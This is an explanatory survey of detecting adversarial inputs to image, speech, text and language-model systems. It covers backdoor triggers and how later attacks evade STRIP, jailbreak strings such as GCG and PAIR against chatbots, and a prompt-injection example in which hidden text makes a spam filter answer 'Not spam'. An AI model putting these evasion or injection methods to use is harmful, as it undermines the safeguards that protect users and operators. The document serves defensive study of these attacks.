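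The same thing happened with real images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues used up to six of BaRT's transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Averaging over many draws also removes the uncertainty that was supposed to hinder the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average prediction over all random modifications is a fixed function of the input. The attacker can estimate that function and attack it like any other classifier. The paper recommends that any fair test include this attack, with enough draws to estimate the average accurately.

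A reclassification-based defence has a similar problem. It needs the classifier's predictions to be stable on clean images, but if they are equally stable on attacked images, comparing predictions cannot distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues suggest that a future defence might avoid the trade-off if only adversarial inputs were unstable, which is close to what the fragility premise assumes.

Randomness helps less, even against an attacker with few attempts, if the attacker can work out the transformations and simulate them on another computer.

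### From robust detection to robust classification

These results leave open whether a better detector could catch every attack within a reasonable budget. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that such a detector would also solve much of the harder problem of classifying attacked images correctly.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it satisfies two conditions:

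- It accepts x and gives it the right label.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the right label or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject images, so it is robust on x only if it correctly labels every image within the allowed distance of x.

Tramèr turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of x, the new classifier works as follows.

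1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at 8/255 and an attacker has changed x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be right, because x̂ is within 8/255 of x. If it rejects x̂, the search for an accepted image within 4/255 of x̂ will succeed, because the detector accepts x and x is within that distance. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so the detector's label for it must also be right.

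Error-correcting codes work similarly. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, because the search in the second step is intractable for a neural network. But the construction can still be used to check published claims. If a detector's reported performance implies a classifier much better than any yet built, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the tests were too weak.

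Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, including three described in earlier sections. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This estimate treats the attacks in each paper as the strongest possible.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy | Best known classifier at half the budget |
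|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Logit shifts under noise | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Noise plus attack steps | ImageNet, L-infinity of 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time. For feature squeezing, the comparison depends on which results go into the formula. Its overall ImageNet figures (69.7% classifier accuracy, 14.1% of attacks missed and 8.3% false positives) would give only about 47%, below the best classifier's 54%.

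The check can identify claims that look too good, but a claim that passes it can still be wrong, as the noise test shows. The test's implied accuracy was lower than that of the best classifier, so the check gave no reason to doubt it, but adaptive attacks later reduced the test's detection rate to zero.

An implausibly large claim isn't necessarily false either. Unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier, which would make a very slow robust classifier less surprising. Tramèr doubts this, because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples already gives 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and the hard part is getting the same accuracy on new images.

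The reduction also works in the other direction. Tramèr turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector checks every image within ε/2 of the input and rejects the input if any of them gets a different label. This is an extreme form of reclassification-based defence that checks every nearby image instead of a few modified copies. It requires a robust classifier. Most ordinary classifiers mislabel some image close to almost every clean image, so a detector built from one would reject nearly everything.

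Provable defences closely follow the predicted pattern. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs roughly doubles the perturbation size a defence can handle, which is useful but much less than many detection papers implied.

The proof relies on adding two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the size of the altered block of pixels, doesn't add in this way. A single patch covering two small stickers in opposite corners would fill most of the picture. The reduction therefore doesn't apply to patches.

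## Attacks whose features are strong: patches, physical objects and backdoor triggers

Someone who alters a real object to fool a camera has no control over the picture the camera takes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list what an altered road sign has to withstand. The camera's distance and angle vary, as do the light and background. A very faint pattern may not register on the camera's sensor, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. An attack that works despite all this already survives larger changes than most squeezers make, so the premise that adversarial features are fragile looks doubtful here.

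### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, handled the changing view by looking for an alteration that works on average over many simulated views. This is the averaging technique that attackers also use against randomised detectors. The attacker maximizes

E[log P(y_t | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

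Here t is a random view, P is the classifier's probability for the target class y_t, d measures the visible difference between the altered and original objects in that view, and λ is the weight on this difference. For flat pictures, the views varied in scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4% of random views on average. Covering a wider range of views generally required a larger alteration.

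Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface colours and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints.

| Object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier's labels were still less stable for the altered objects than for the unaltered prints, which it recognised in every photograph. If two photographs of the altered baseball were independent draws from the table, their labels would differ more than half the time. A system with several cameras might exploit that. But a squeezer changes an image far less than walking around the object does, and a detector with a single image can't produce a new viewpoint.

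Eykholt and colleagues attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers that resembled street art. They restricted the change to the surface of the sign, penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce, and optimised over real photographs as well as simulated changes. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. One classifier classified it as a 45 speed limit sign from all 15 positions, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a car driving towards it. A second classifier classified the version made for it as an 80 speed limit sign from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

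Some of these errors had small margins. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the first classifier gave the speed-limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31, a logit margin of about 0.18. A mild blur could easily have changed that label. The second classifier, from 10 feet straight ahead, gave the speed-limit sign 0.98, a margin of about 5. So even when no squeezer can remove the stickers, some predictions may lie close to a decision boundary, and a defence that reclassifies modified inputs might catch those frames.

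Cropping gives some evidence of this. Eykholt and colleagues normally cropped each picture by hand to match those used to optimise the attack. With random crops that kept most of the sign, the first classifier misclassified 90% of the pictures and labelled 70% as the intended speed limit. The second misclassified all of them and labelled 60% as the intended speed limit. Cropping rarely restored "stop", but it fairly often produced a different wrong sign, which a detector that compares labels would flag.

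*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an early dispute over whether physical attacks threaten real systems. One group reported that these attacks rarely work under realistic changes of view. After Athalye, Eykholt and their colleagues built attacks that did, the first group found that the altered stop signs did not fool the best object-detection networks, which locate objects in a scene as well as labelling them. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their attack to one of these networks. By 2025, the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues listed dozens of physical attacks, including patterned clothing aimed at networks that detect people and projected light aimed at networks that read traffic signs.

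### Patches, and what squeezing does to them

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide their attack. They trained a bright, round sticker to make a classifier output "toaster" whatever else was in the picture, by pasting it onto many images at random positions, sizes and angles. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked much less well. The sticker had to fill a large part of the view to fool a phone app that they had not trained it on.

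A small patch can dominate a large picture because of how a classifier combines evidence. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) found that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. Each of the network's final features depends on a region up to 483 pixels across, wider than the whole picture, so the patch can influence most of them. The patch also produces unusually large feature values, which can outweigh the rest when the network averages its features. If nine regions each give "banana" a score of 5, the tenth region gives "toaster" a score of 100, and all other scores are 0, the averages are 4.5 for banana and 10 for toaster.

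The usual squeezers leave these features mostly intact. Rounding to 5 bits changes each pixel's value only slightly, while a patch can use the full range of values. A two-by-two median filter removes details about a pixel wide, but a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph is about 32 pixels across, and one designed to work when photographed probably relies on coarser shapes than the filter removes.

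Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested feature squeezing on object detection by applying it to each region that the network proposed as a possible object. The attacks made the network mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that wasn't there. The table gives the AUROCs on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

| Attacker's aim | Faint noise, VOC | Stickers, VOC | Faint noise, COCO | Stickers, COCO |
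|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| Hidden object | 0.620 | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.687 |
| False object | 0.597 | 0.653 | 0.578 | 0.540 |

These scores are poor, but squeezing did slightly better against stickers than against faint noise in five of the six comparisons, so the stickers' strength can't be the main reason. The faint noise came from BIM, which had already been hard to detect in ordinary classification. Li and colleagues also added the stickers digitally, so printing and photography didn't weaken them.

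Feature squeezing did worse on 1,000 altered stop signs. It detected 3% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and 8% at a false positive rate of 10%, so it flagged altered signs less often than clean regions. The detector that Li and colleagues proposed caught 89% at a false positive rate of 5%. It works on the unmodified image, learning which surroundings normally go with each kind of object, and raises an alarm when, for example, a speed limit sign appears where the rest of the scene suggests a stop sign.

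Some attacks on cameras are themselves modifications of the image. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack in which sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Transfuser, a driving system, scored 100 on a simulated route without the attack, 36 when the attack blurred one frame in eleven, and 0.13 when it blurred every frame. The score combines distance covered with penalties for collisions and ignored traffic signals. Intermediate figures such as the 36 are rough, because each result comes from a single route of about a kilometre and the results for two other attacks varied erratically.

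A detector that blurs its copy would probably measure little change in a picture that is already blurred. But a simple measure of sharpness detected every blurred frame with under 1% false positives. It detected none of the frames in which an attacker had added faint ghost objects. Sahu and colleagues' own detector, which checks for inconsistencies between three cameras and between successive frames, classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, but they had trained it on the same three attacks, and none of the attackers knew about it.

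### Covering parts of the image

A patch may be strong, but it occupies only one area of the image, so covering that area removes the whole attack, whatever the patch's colours or shapes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence based on this. It still needs predictions on clean images to stay the same when those images are modified, but it doesn't rely on the attack being fragile.

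The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one covers it completely. For an image n pixels wide, a patch at most p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart. The first covers pixels 0 to 63, so it contains any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32. A patch that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second mask. Using six positions in each direction gives 36 masks.

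PatchCleanser then classifies the image in up to two rounds.

1. Classify 36 copies, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose label is in the minority and add every possible second mask to it. If all 36 results agree, return their label.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". Most masks miss the patch, so most masked copies are still labelled "cat". The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", and a mask that covers only part of it might give "fox". PatchCleanser then adds a second mask to the "dog" and "fox" copies, trying each mask in turn. Every result for the "dog" copy is still "dog", because the patch is already hidden. For the "fox" copy, one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the result to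 "dog". PatchCleanser therefore discards "fox" and returns "dog".

This becomes a guarantee for any image that the classifier labels correctly, without a patch, under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 different masked images, including those in which both masks are in the same place. The proof rules out each way of returning a wrong label:

- All the copies in the first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch. That copy is identical to a masked clean image, which the classifier gets right.
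- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label.
- A wrong majority label cannot win by default. The correct label would then be in the minority, and the copy with the patch covered would pass the second round.

The argument holds for any patch of the assumed size and shape, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so it avoids the uncertainty of adaptive tests. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a vision transformer that had an accuracy of 84.8% without the defence.

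| Assumed size of a square patch | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% of pixels | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% of pixels | 83.8% | 59.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images with the guarantee, though the classifier may also withstand real patches on some of the others. For a patch that covers a quarter of the image, certified accuracy falls to 20.5%. The check requires the correct label, so it can be run on test images but cannot tell an operator whether a particular incoming image is safe. The guarantee depends on how well the classifier copes with masks, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) tries to improve certified accuracy by changing how the classifier is trained.

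The defender also has to guess the patch's size and shape. If the guess is too large, fewer images get the guarantee, and if it is too small, the guarantee fails. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the pixels and 45.8% against two separate squares covering 1% each. Masking offers no comparable guarantee against faint noise spread over the whole picture, since a 64-pixel mask leaves about 92% of the noise in place. The altered turtle would cause the same problem because its whole surface carries the attack.

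Certification is also slow, at 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of the images.

An earlier defence, Minority Reports, only raises an alarm when masked copies of an image disagree. In its simplest form, such a detector needs correct predictions under each single mask, because one correct copy is enough to prevent agreement on a wrong label. Xiang and colleagues found that it could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, but when they adjusted it to keep accuracy on clean images at about 84%, it certified about 60%, about the same as PatchCleanser. An attacker can also make it raise an alarm on every image, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

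### When stability is the warning sign

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them all the same label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs that label whenever the trigger appears.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. They put a nine-pixel square in the corner of 600 training images and labelled them all "7". The resulting model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, and classified 99.86% of digits with the square as "7".

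This reliability makes the trigger detectable. STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") blends each input image with other randomly chosen images. Blending an ordinary 8 with a 3 should change the prediction or make the classifier less confident, but if an image contains a trigger that survives the blending, the classifier still confidently predicts 7. STRIP therefore treats an unusually stable prediction as a sign of a trigger, which is the opposite of the rule in feature squeezing.

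STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions on N blended copies,

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

where y_{n,i} is the probability of class i on copy n. It raises an alarm if H is too low. Here is an invented example with two copies:

| Incoming image | Blended with a 3 | Blended with a 5 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 8 | "3" 97%, "8" 3% | "5" 95%, "8" 5% | 0.24 |
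| 8 with the trigger | "7" 99.8%, "8" 0.2% | "7" 100% | 0.01 |

For the square trigger, Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.026 to keep false positives at 1%. At that threshold, STRIP would pass the clean digit and flag the one with the trigger.

The formula averages the entropy of each copy's prediction, so it measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy, not whether the copies agree. If the classifier had been completely certain of "3" on one copy and "5" on the other, the average entropy would be 0 and STRIP would flag the clean digit, even though its label had changed each time. The method works because blended images usually leave a classifier somewhat unsure. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) instead describes the score as the entropy of the averaged prediction. That version would give the clean digit about 1.2 and the triggered one still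 about 0.01, a much wider gap.

With 100 blended copies per image and a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected 98.15% of digits with the square. It detected every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the lowest entropy was 0.029 for clean images, and the highest was below 0.00000001 for triggered images. Ten copies were enough on the traffic signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification time of 4.6 milliseconds. Like feature squeezing, STRIP needs only clean inputs to set its threshold.

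Gao and colleagues describe a related test, SentiNet, which finds the part of an image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto clean images. If most of those images then get the wrong label with high confidence, the pasted part is suspicious. The test suits both patches and backdoor triggers, but it works less well when the trigger is large.

### Triggers that STRIP misses

STRIP depends on the trigger surviving blending and working on any image. Later attacks used triggers that lack one of these properties.

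STRIP can miss faint triggers because the picture it lays on top can wipe them out. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP caught 96% of faint triggers on CIFAR-10, but only 74% on traffic signs and 63% on pictures of clothing. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), STRIP also fails when the trigger overlaps the main content, though it works when the trigger is in a corner. *MISA* (2021) shows examples in which triggers over the main content produced higher entropy than clean images, so no threshold could separate the two. But Gao and colleagues had detected a large cartoon trigger laid over the whole picture, so overlap alone doesn't always defeat STRIP.

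In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the attacker deliberately makes the trigger less reliable. The trigger's effect quickly disappears under stronger blending, and the entropy of triggered inputs overlaps with that of clean ones. The attack succeeds less often but avoids detection, which is worthwhile if the attacker needs only one success.

Other triggers work only with particular content. Gao and colleagues tested one that succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They acknowledge that STRIP can't reliably detect such triggers unless the defender already has examples. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that STRIP has a similar weakness when applied to malware classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.801 against a universal trigger and below 0.486 against a selective one.

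An attacker who controls training can also manipulate the entropy. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a model to give random labels to blended images that contained the trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images became similar, but they also rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. Gao and colleagues argued that a defender would notice such high values on clean images. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided these high values by penalising any departure from the original entropies during retraining. The entropies of clean and triggered images were then nearly identical and looked normal. The trigger still worked 95.16% of the time, down from 99.97%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 99.12% to 97.36%.

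### Why one test cannot raise both alarms

Some attacks make predictions unusually fragile and others make them unusually stable, so a defender might want an alarm for both. If the detector only checks whether a single modified copy keeps the original label, raising an alarm for both changed and unchanged labels would flag every input.

A continuous score allows two thresholds, one for each extreme, but clean inputs tend to fall at one end of the range. Most clean predictions barely move under a mild blur, while most become uncertain or change when the input is blended with another picture. Flagging both extremes would work only where attacked inputs are even more stable than clean ones, as in the tests in which feature squeezing's AUROC fell close to zero, and the defender would have to know very precisely how stable clean inputs are.

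The practical alternative is to run two tests: one modifies the input mildly and flags it if the predicted class changes, and the other modifies it strongly and flags it if the class stays the same. If the first has a false positive rate of 5% and the second 1%, together they flag at most 6% of clean inputs. An attacker who knows about both tests can try to create features strong enough to survive a blur but too weak to survive having another picture overlaid. The content of an ordinary photograph has the same two properties, so neither test would flag the attack.

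## The same test on text, speech and language-model prompts

A blur does little harm to most photographs because neighbouring pixels, unlike neighbouring words, carry much the same information. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a defence that transforms its input needs a new transformation for each kind of data. For text and speech, the designer has to find a change that disrupts an attack but keeps the meaning. For chatbots, the designer also has to decide when two written answers count as the same.

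### Replacing rare words with common ones

Attacks on text classifiers usually swap a few words for near-synonyms until the predicted class changes. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new words tend to be much rarer than the old ones. One attack on RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify the long film reviews in the IMDb dataset as positive or negative, typically replaced words that occurred about 660 times in the training data with words that occurred about 40 times. A classifier is trained on few examples of a rare word, which probably makes its response to that word easier to exploit.

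Their detector, FGWS, tries to reverse the swap.

1. Find every word that is rarer in the training data than a set limit.
2. Look up its synonyms and words with similar uses, and substitute the most common of them if it is more common than the original.
3. Classify the new text, and raise an alarm if the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen by more than a threshold.

In one example, RoBERTa rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with probability 0.999. An attack called PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the prediction became negative with probability 0.563. FGWS happened to restore both original words, and the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.001, which gives a score of 0.56.

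The table shows the detection rates on IMDb and on SST-2, a collection of much shorter texts. The false positive rates were 9.3% and 11.4%.

| Attack | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic search | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |

Mozes and colleagues used the second attack to tune the frequency limit, and the detector did best against that attack on both datasets. The false positive rates are about twice the usual 5% target for image detectors. However, FGWS needs only two classifications per text, and its substitutions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean reviews by just 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2.

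An attacker doesn't have to choose rare words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues allowed the attacks to use only substitutes as common as the originals. The attacks succeeded much less often because they had fewer words to choose from, but whether FGWS would catch the successful ones remained an open question. A later test suggests that FGWS can miss most of them when the attacker chooses words in another way. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) ran FGWS against BAE, an attack that uses a language model to find words that fit the context. FGWS detected 18.5% of the attacked texts in a set of short Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

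### Removing one word at a time

Mosca and colleagues built a detector that doesn't depend on word frequency. They reasoned that an attack changes as few words as possible, so each changed word must have a large effect on the prediction. Their detector replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, then records the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A negative value means that replacing the word changed the prediction.

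In their example, a hostile review called a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then rated the review positive.

| Word removed | Lead, original review | Lead, attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
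| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either of the attacker's words restores the correct class, while the original review stays negative even without "worst". The detector sorts these numbers and passes them to a small classifier, which Mosca and colleagues trained on 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked IMDb reviews. The detector caught 95.2% of attacks on other IMDb reviews, with a false positive rate of 10.5%. A threshold that flagged more reviews raised these rates to 98.4% and 17.7%.

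The same detector did much worse on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It still caught about 85% of PWWS attacks, but judging from its scores, it also flagged roughly a third or more of the clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter, and those words then look like an attacker's substitutions.

Modifying text can change its correct label, whereas a mild blur doesn't change which animal a photo shows. Removing "not" from "I would not recommend this film" makes it a positive review, so the classifier is right to change its answer. This is less likely in long reviews, because the writer usually expresses the same opinion several times. So for text, the fragility premise's assumption that legitimate inputs keep their label depends heavily on how much the text repeats itself.

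The detector is also slow on long texts, since a review of 300 words needs 301 classifications. Mosca and colleagues left tests against adaptive attackers for later work. They found that the detector relied most on the first three numbers in the sorted list, probably because most attacks change only two or three words. An attacker who spread a weaker effect over many words might evade detection.

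### Comparing two transcripts

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a string of text. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that the recogniser transcribes a command that nobody spoke. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used target phrases such as "browse to evil dot com". Their detector transcribes each recording twice, before and after modifying it, and compares the transcripts by character error rate:

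CER(a, b) = edit distance between a and b / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google". After resampling, the transcript was "this is no place for you", which is what the speaker had said. The second transcript has 24 characters and the first has 10, so the edit distance is at least 14 and the error rate is at least 14/24, or about 0.58. One clean recording gave the same transcript after all five modifications tested, so its error rate was 0.

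Three of the modifications resemble the squeezers for images. One stores each sample of the sound wave with only 6 bits, another lowers the sampling rate and then restores it, and the third quietens very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. The Mel method keeps only the loudness in 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, and estimates the rest of the wave. Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats the voice as a sound source passing through a filter representing the vocal tract. It keeps the filter's settings for each 25-millisecond window and passes random noise through the filter to make a new recording.

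Hussain and colleagues first tested four static attacks on 100 recordings. They then built an adaptive attack to find noise that would produce the target phrase both before and after the modification. The attack could change each audio sample by at most 500, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767.

| Modification | AUROC, static attacks | AUROC, adaptive attack | Average largest change in the adaptive attack |
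|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.91–1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Fewer bits | 0.92–1.00 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Filtering | 0.92–1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Mel | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97 | 500 |
| LPC | 0.91–1.00 | 0.94 | 500 |

The lowest static scores mostly came from an attack that only garbles the transcript. Undoing a garbled word or two changes few characters, whereas undoing a targeted attack replaces the whole phrase. The detector still caught nearly all examples from another static attack, which used noise designed to survive being played aloud in a room.

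Against the adaptive attacker, the three simple modifications failed completely. Filtering barely increased the average change the attacker needed, which was 81 for an undefended recogniser. The Mel and LPC methods worked until Hussain and colleagues raised the attacker's limit to 4,000. Their AUROCs then fell to 0.48 and 0.21, with average changes of more than 2,000. Noise that strong is easy to hear, and even a change of 500 is slightly louder, relative to the speaker, than the background noise in a quiet room.

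Hussain and colleagues argue that speech is harder to attack than images because both versions of the recording must produce the whole target phrase, while an image and its modified copy only need to share a class. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the search method. With the limit at 500, the attack on the Mel method produced the exact target phrase from the unmodified recording only 34% of the time. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded with a far smaller change. The search clearly had difficulty finding noise that made both versions produce the phrase, and a better search might succeed with quieter noise.

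Character error rate also ignores meaning. "Do not pay" and "do now pay" differ by one character in ten, so their error rate is 0.1, less than a harmless misspelling of a long name might cause. Mumcu and Yilmaz show a related problem with a different recogniser. Measured against what the speaker said, one of their attacked recordings had a lower word error rate (0.4) than a clean one (0.5). Their layer regression detector gave the attacked recording a prediction error more than ten times that of the clean one. The detector's AUROC on speech was 0.99, though they tested it only against FGSM.

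### Voting on altered prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer one anyway. Some jailbreaks end with a string of odd characters that a program found by trial and error. The best known of these programs, GCG, uses about 256,000 queries to find one string.

These strings are very brittle. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested GCG on the language models Vicuna and Llama 2, where it succeeded on 98% and 51% of requests, respectively. When they replaced a random 10% of the characters in each string, the success rate fell below 1%.

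SmoothLLM turns this into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each. The change covers the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack or where.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Judge each answer as harmful or not.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

SmoothLLM's vote is a stepwise score like the vote counts for images, but it counts harmful answers instead of unchanged labels. SmoothLLM never compares the answers to the altered copies with the answer to the original prompt, so it is closely related to the reclassification-based defences but not strictly one of them.

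Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack. If a tie counts as safe, as it does in SmoothLLM, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time and ten copies stop it 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, ten copies stop it only 37% of the time, slightly less often than one copy would. Voting therefore strengthens a modification that usually works, but it can't rescue one that usually fails.

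The modification usually works against GCG. With more than six copies and enough replaced characters, SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna, because one safe answer out of two is enough to block the attack.

SmoothLLM's results are weaker for attacks in ordinary language. In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM depends on honest questions still making sense with a few typing errors in them, but a persuasive story does too. As with a sticker on a road sign, the defender can't remove the features the attack relies on without damaging legitimate inputs.

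The damage is noticeable even at mild settings. Changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 76.7% to 70.3%. For GCG strings, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability requires less computation. Robey and colleagues found that such a filter also reduced GCG's success to nearly zero, but was less effective than SmoothLLM against PAIR.

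*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, and trains a small network to choose among them. A paraphrase can disrupt a carefully worded story that would still work with typing errors.

### Turning written answers into a score

Labels from an image classifier can be compared directly. But a chatbot can give two good answers to the same question that share few words, so the defender has to convert them into a comparable form first.

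SmoothLLM uses a judge to classify each answer as harmful or not, so its vote depends on the judge's accuracy. A simple judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats any answer without one as harmful. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a meaningless series of words. Some judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak, so with few copies a heavier modification sometimes made the defence look worse. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM does better when the judge is Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. The defender then has to run a second model and needs about ten passes in all.

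Checking whether a model's response is harmful also misses attacks whose results look innocent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process. For example, a fraudulent email might contain text that makes a spam filter answer "Not spam", which is neither harmful nor a refusal.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a model's answers to altered copies of an input differ from one another, rather than judging the content. By default, the detector makes eight copies.

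1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers by averaging numerical representations of its words.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of answers, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
3. For each answer, divide its similarities to all the answers by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between every two of these sets, and raise an alarm if the largest value reaches a threshold.

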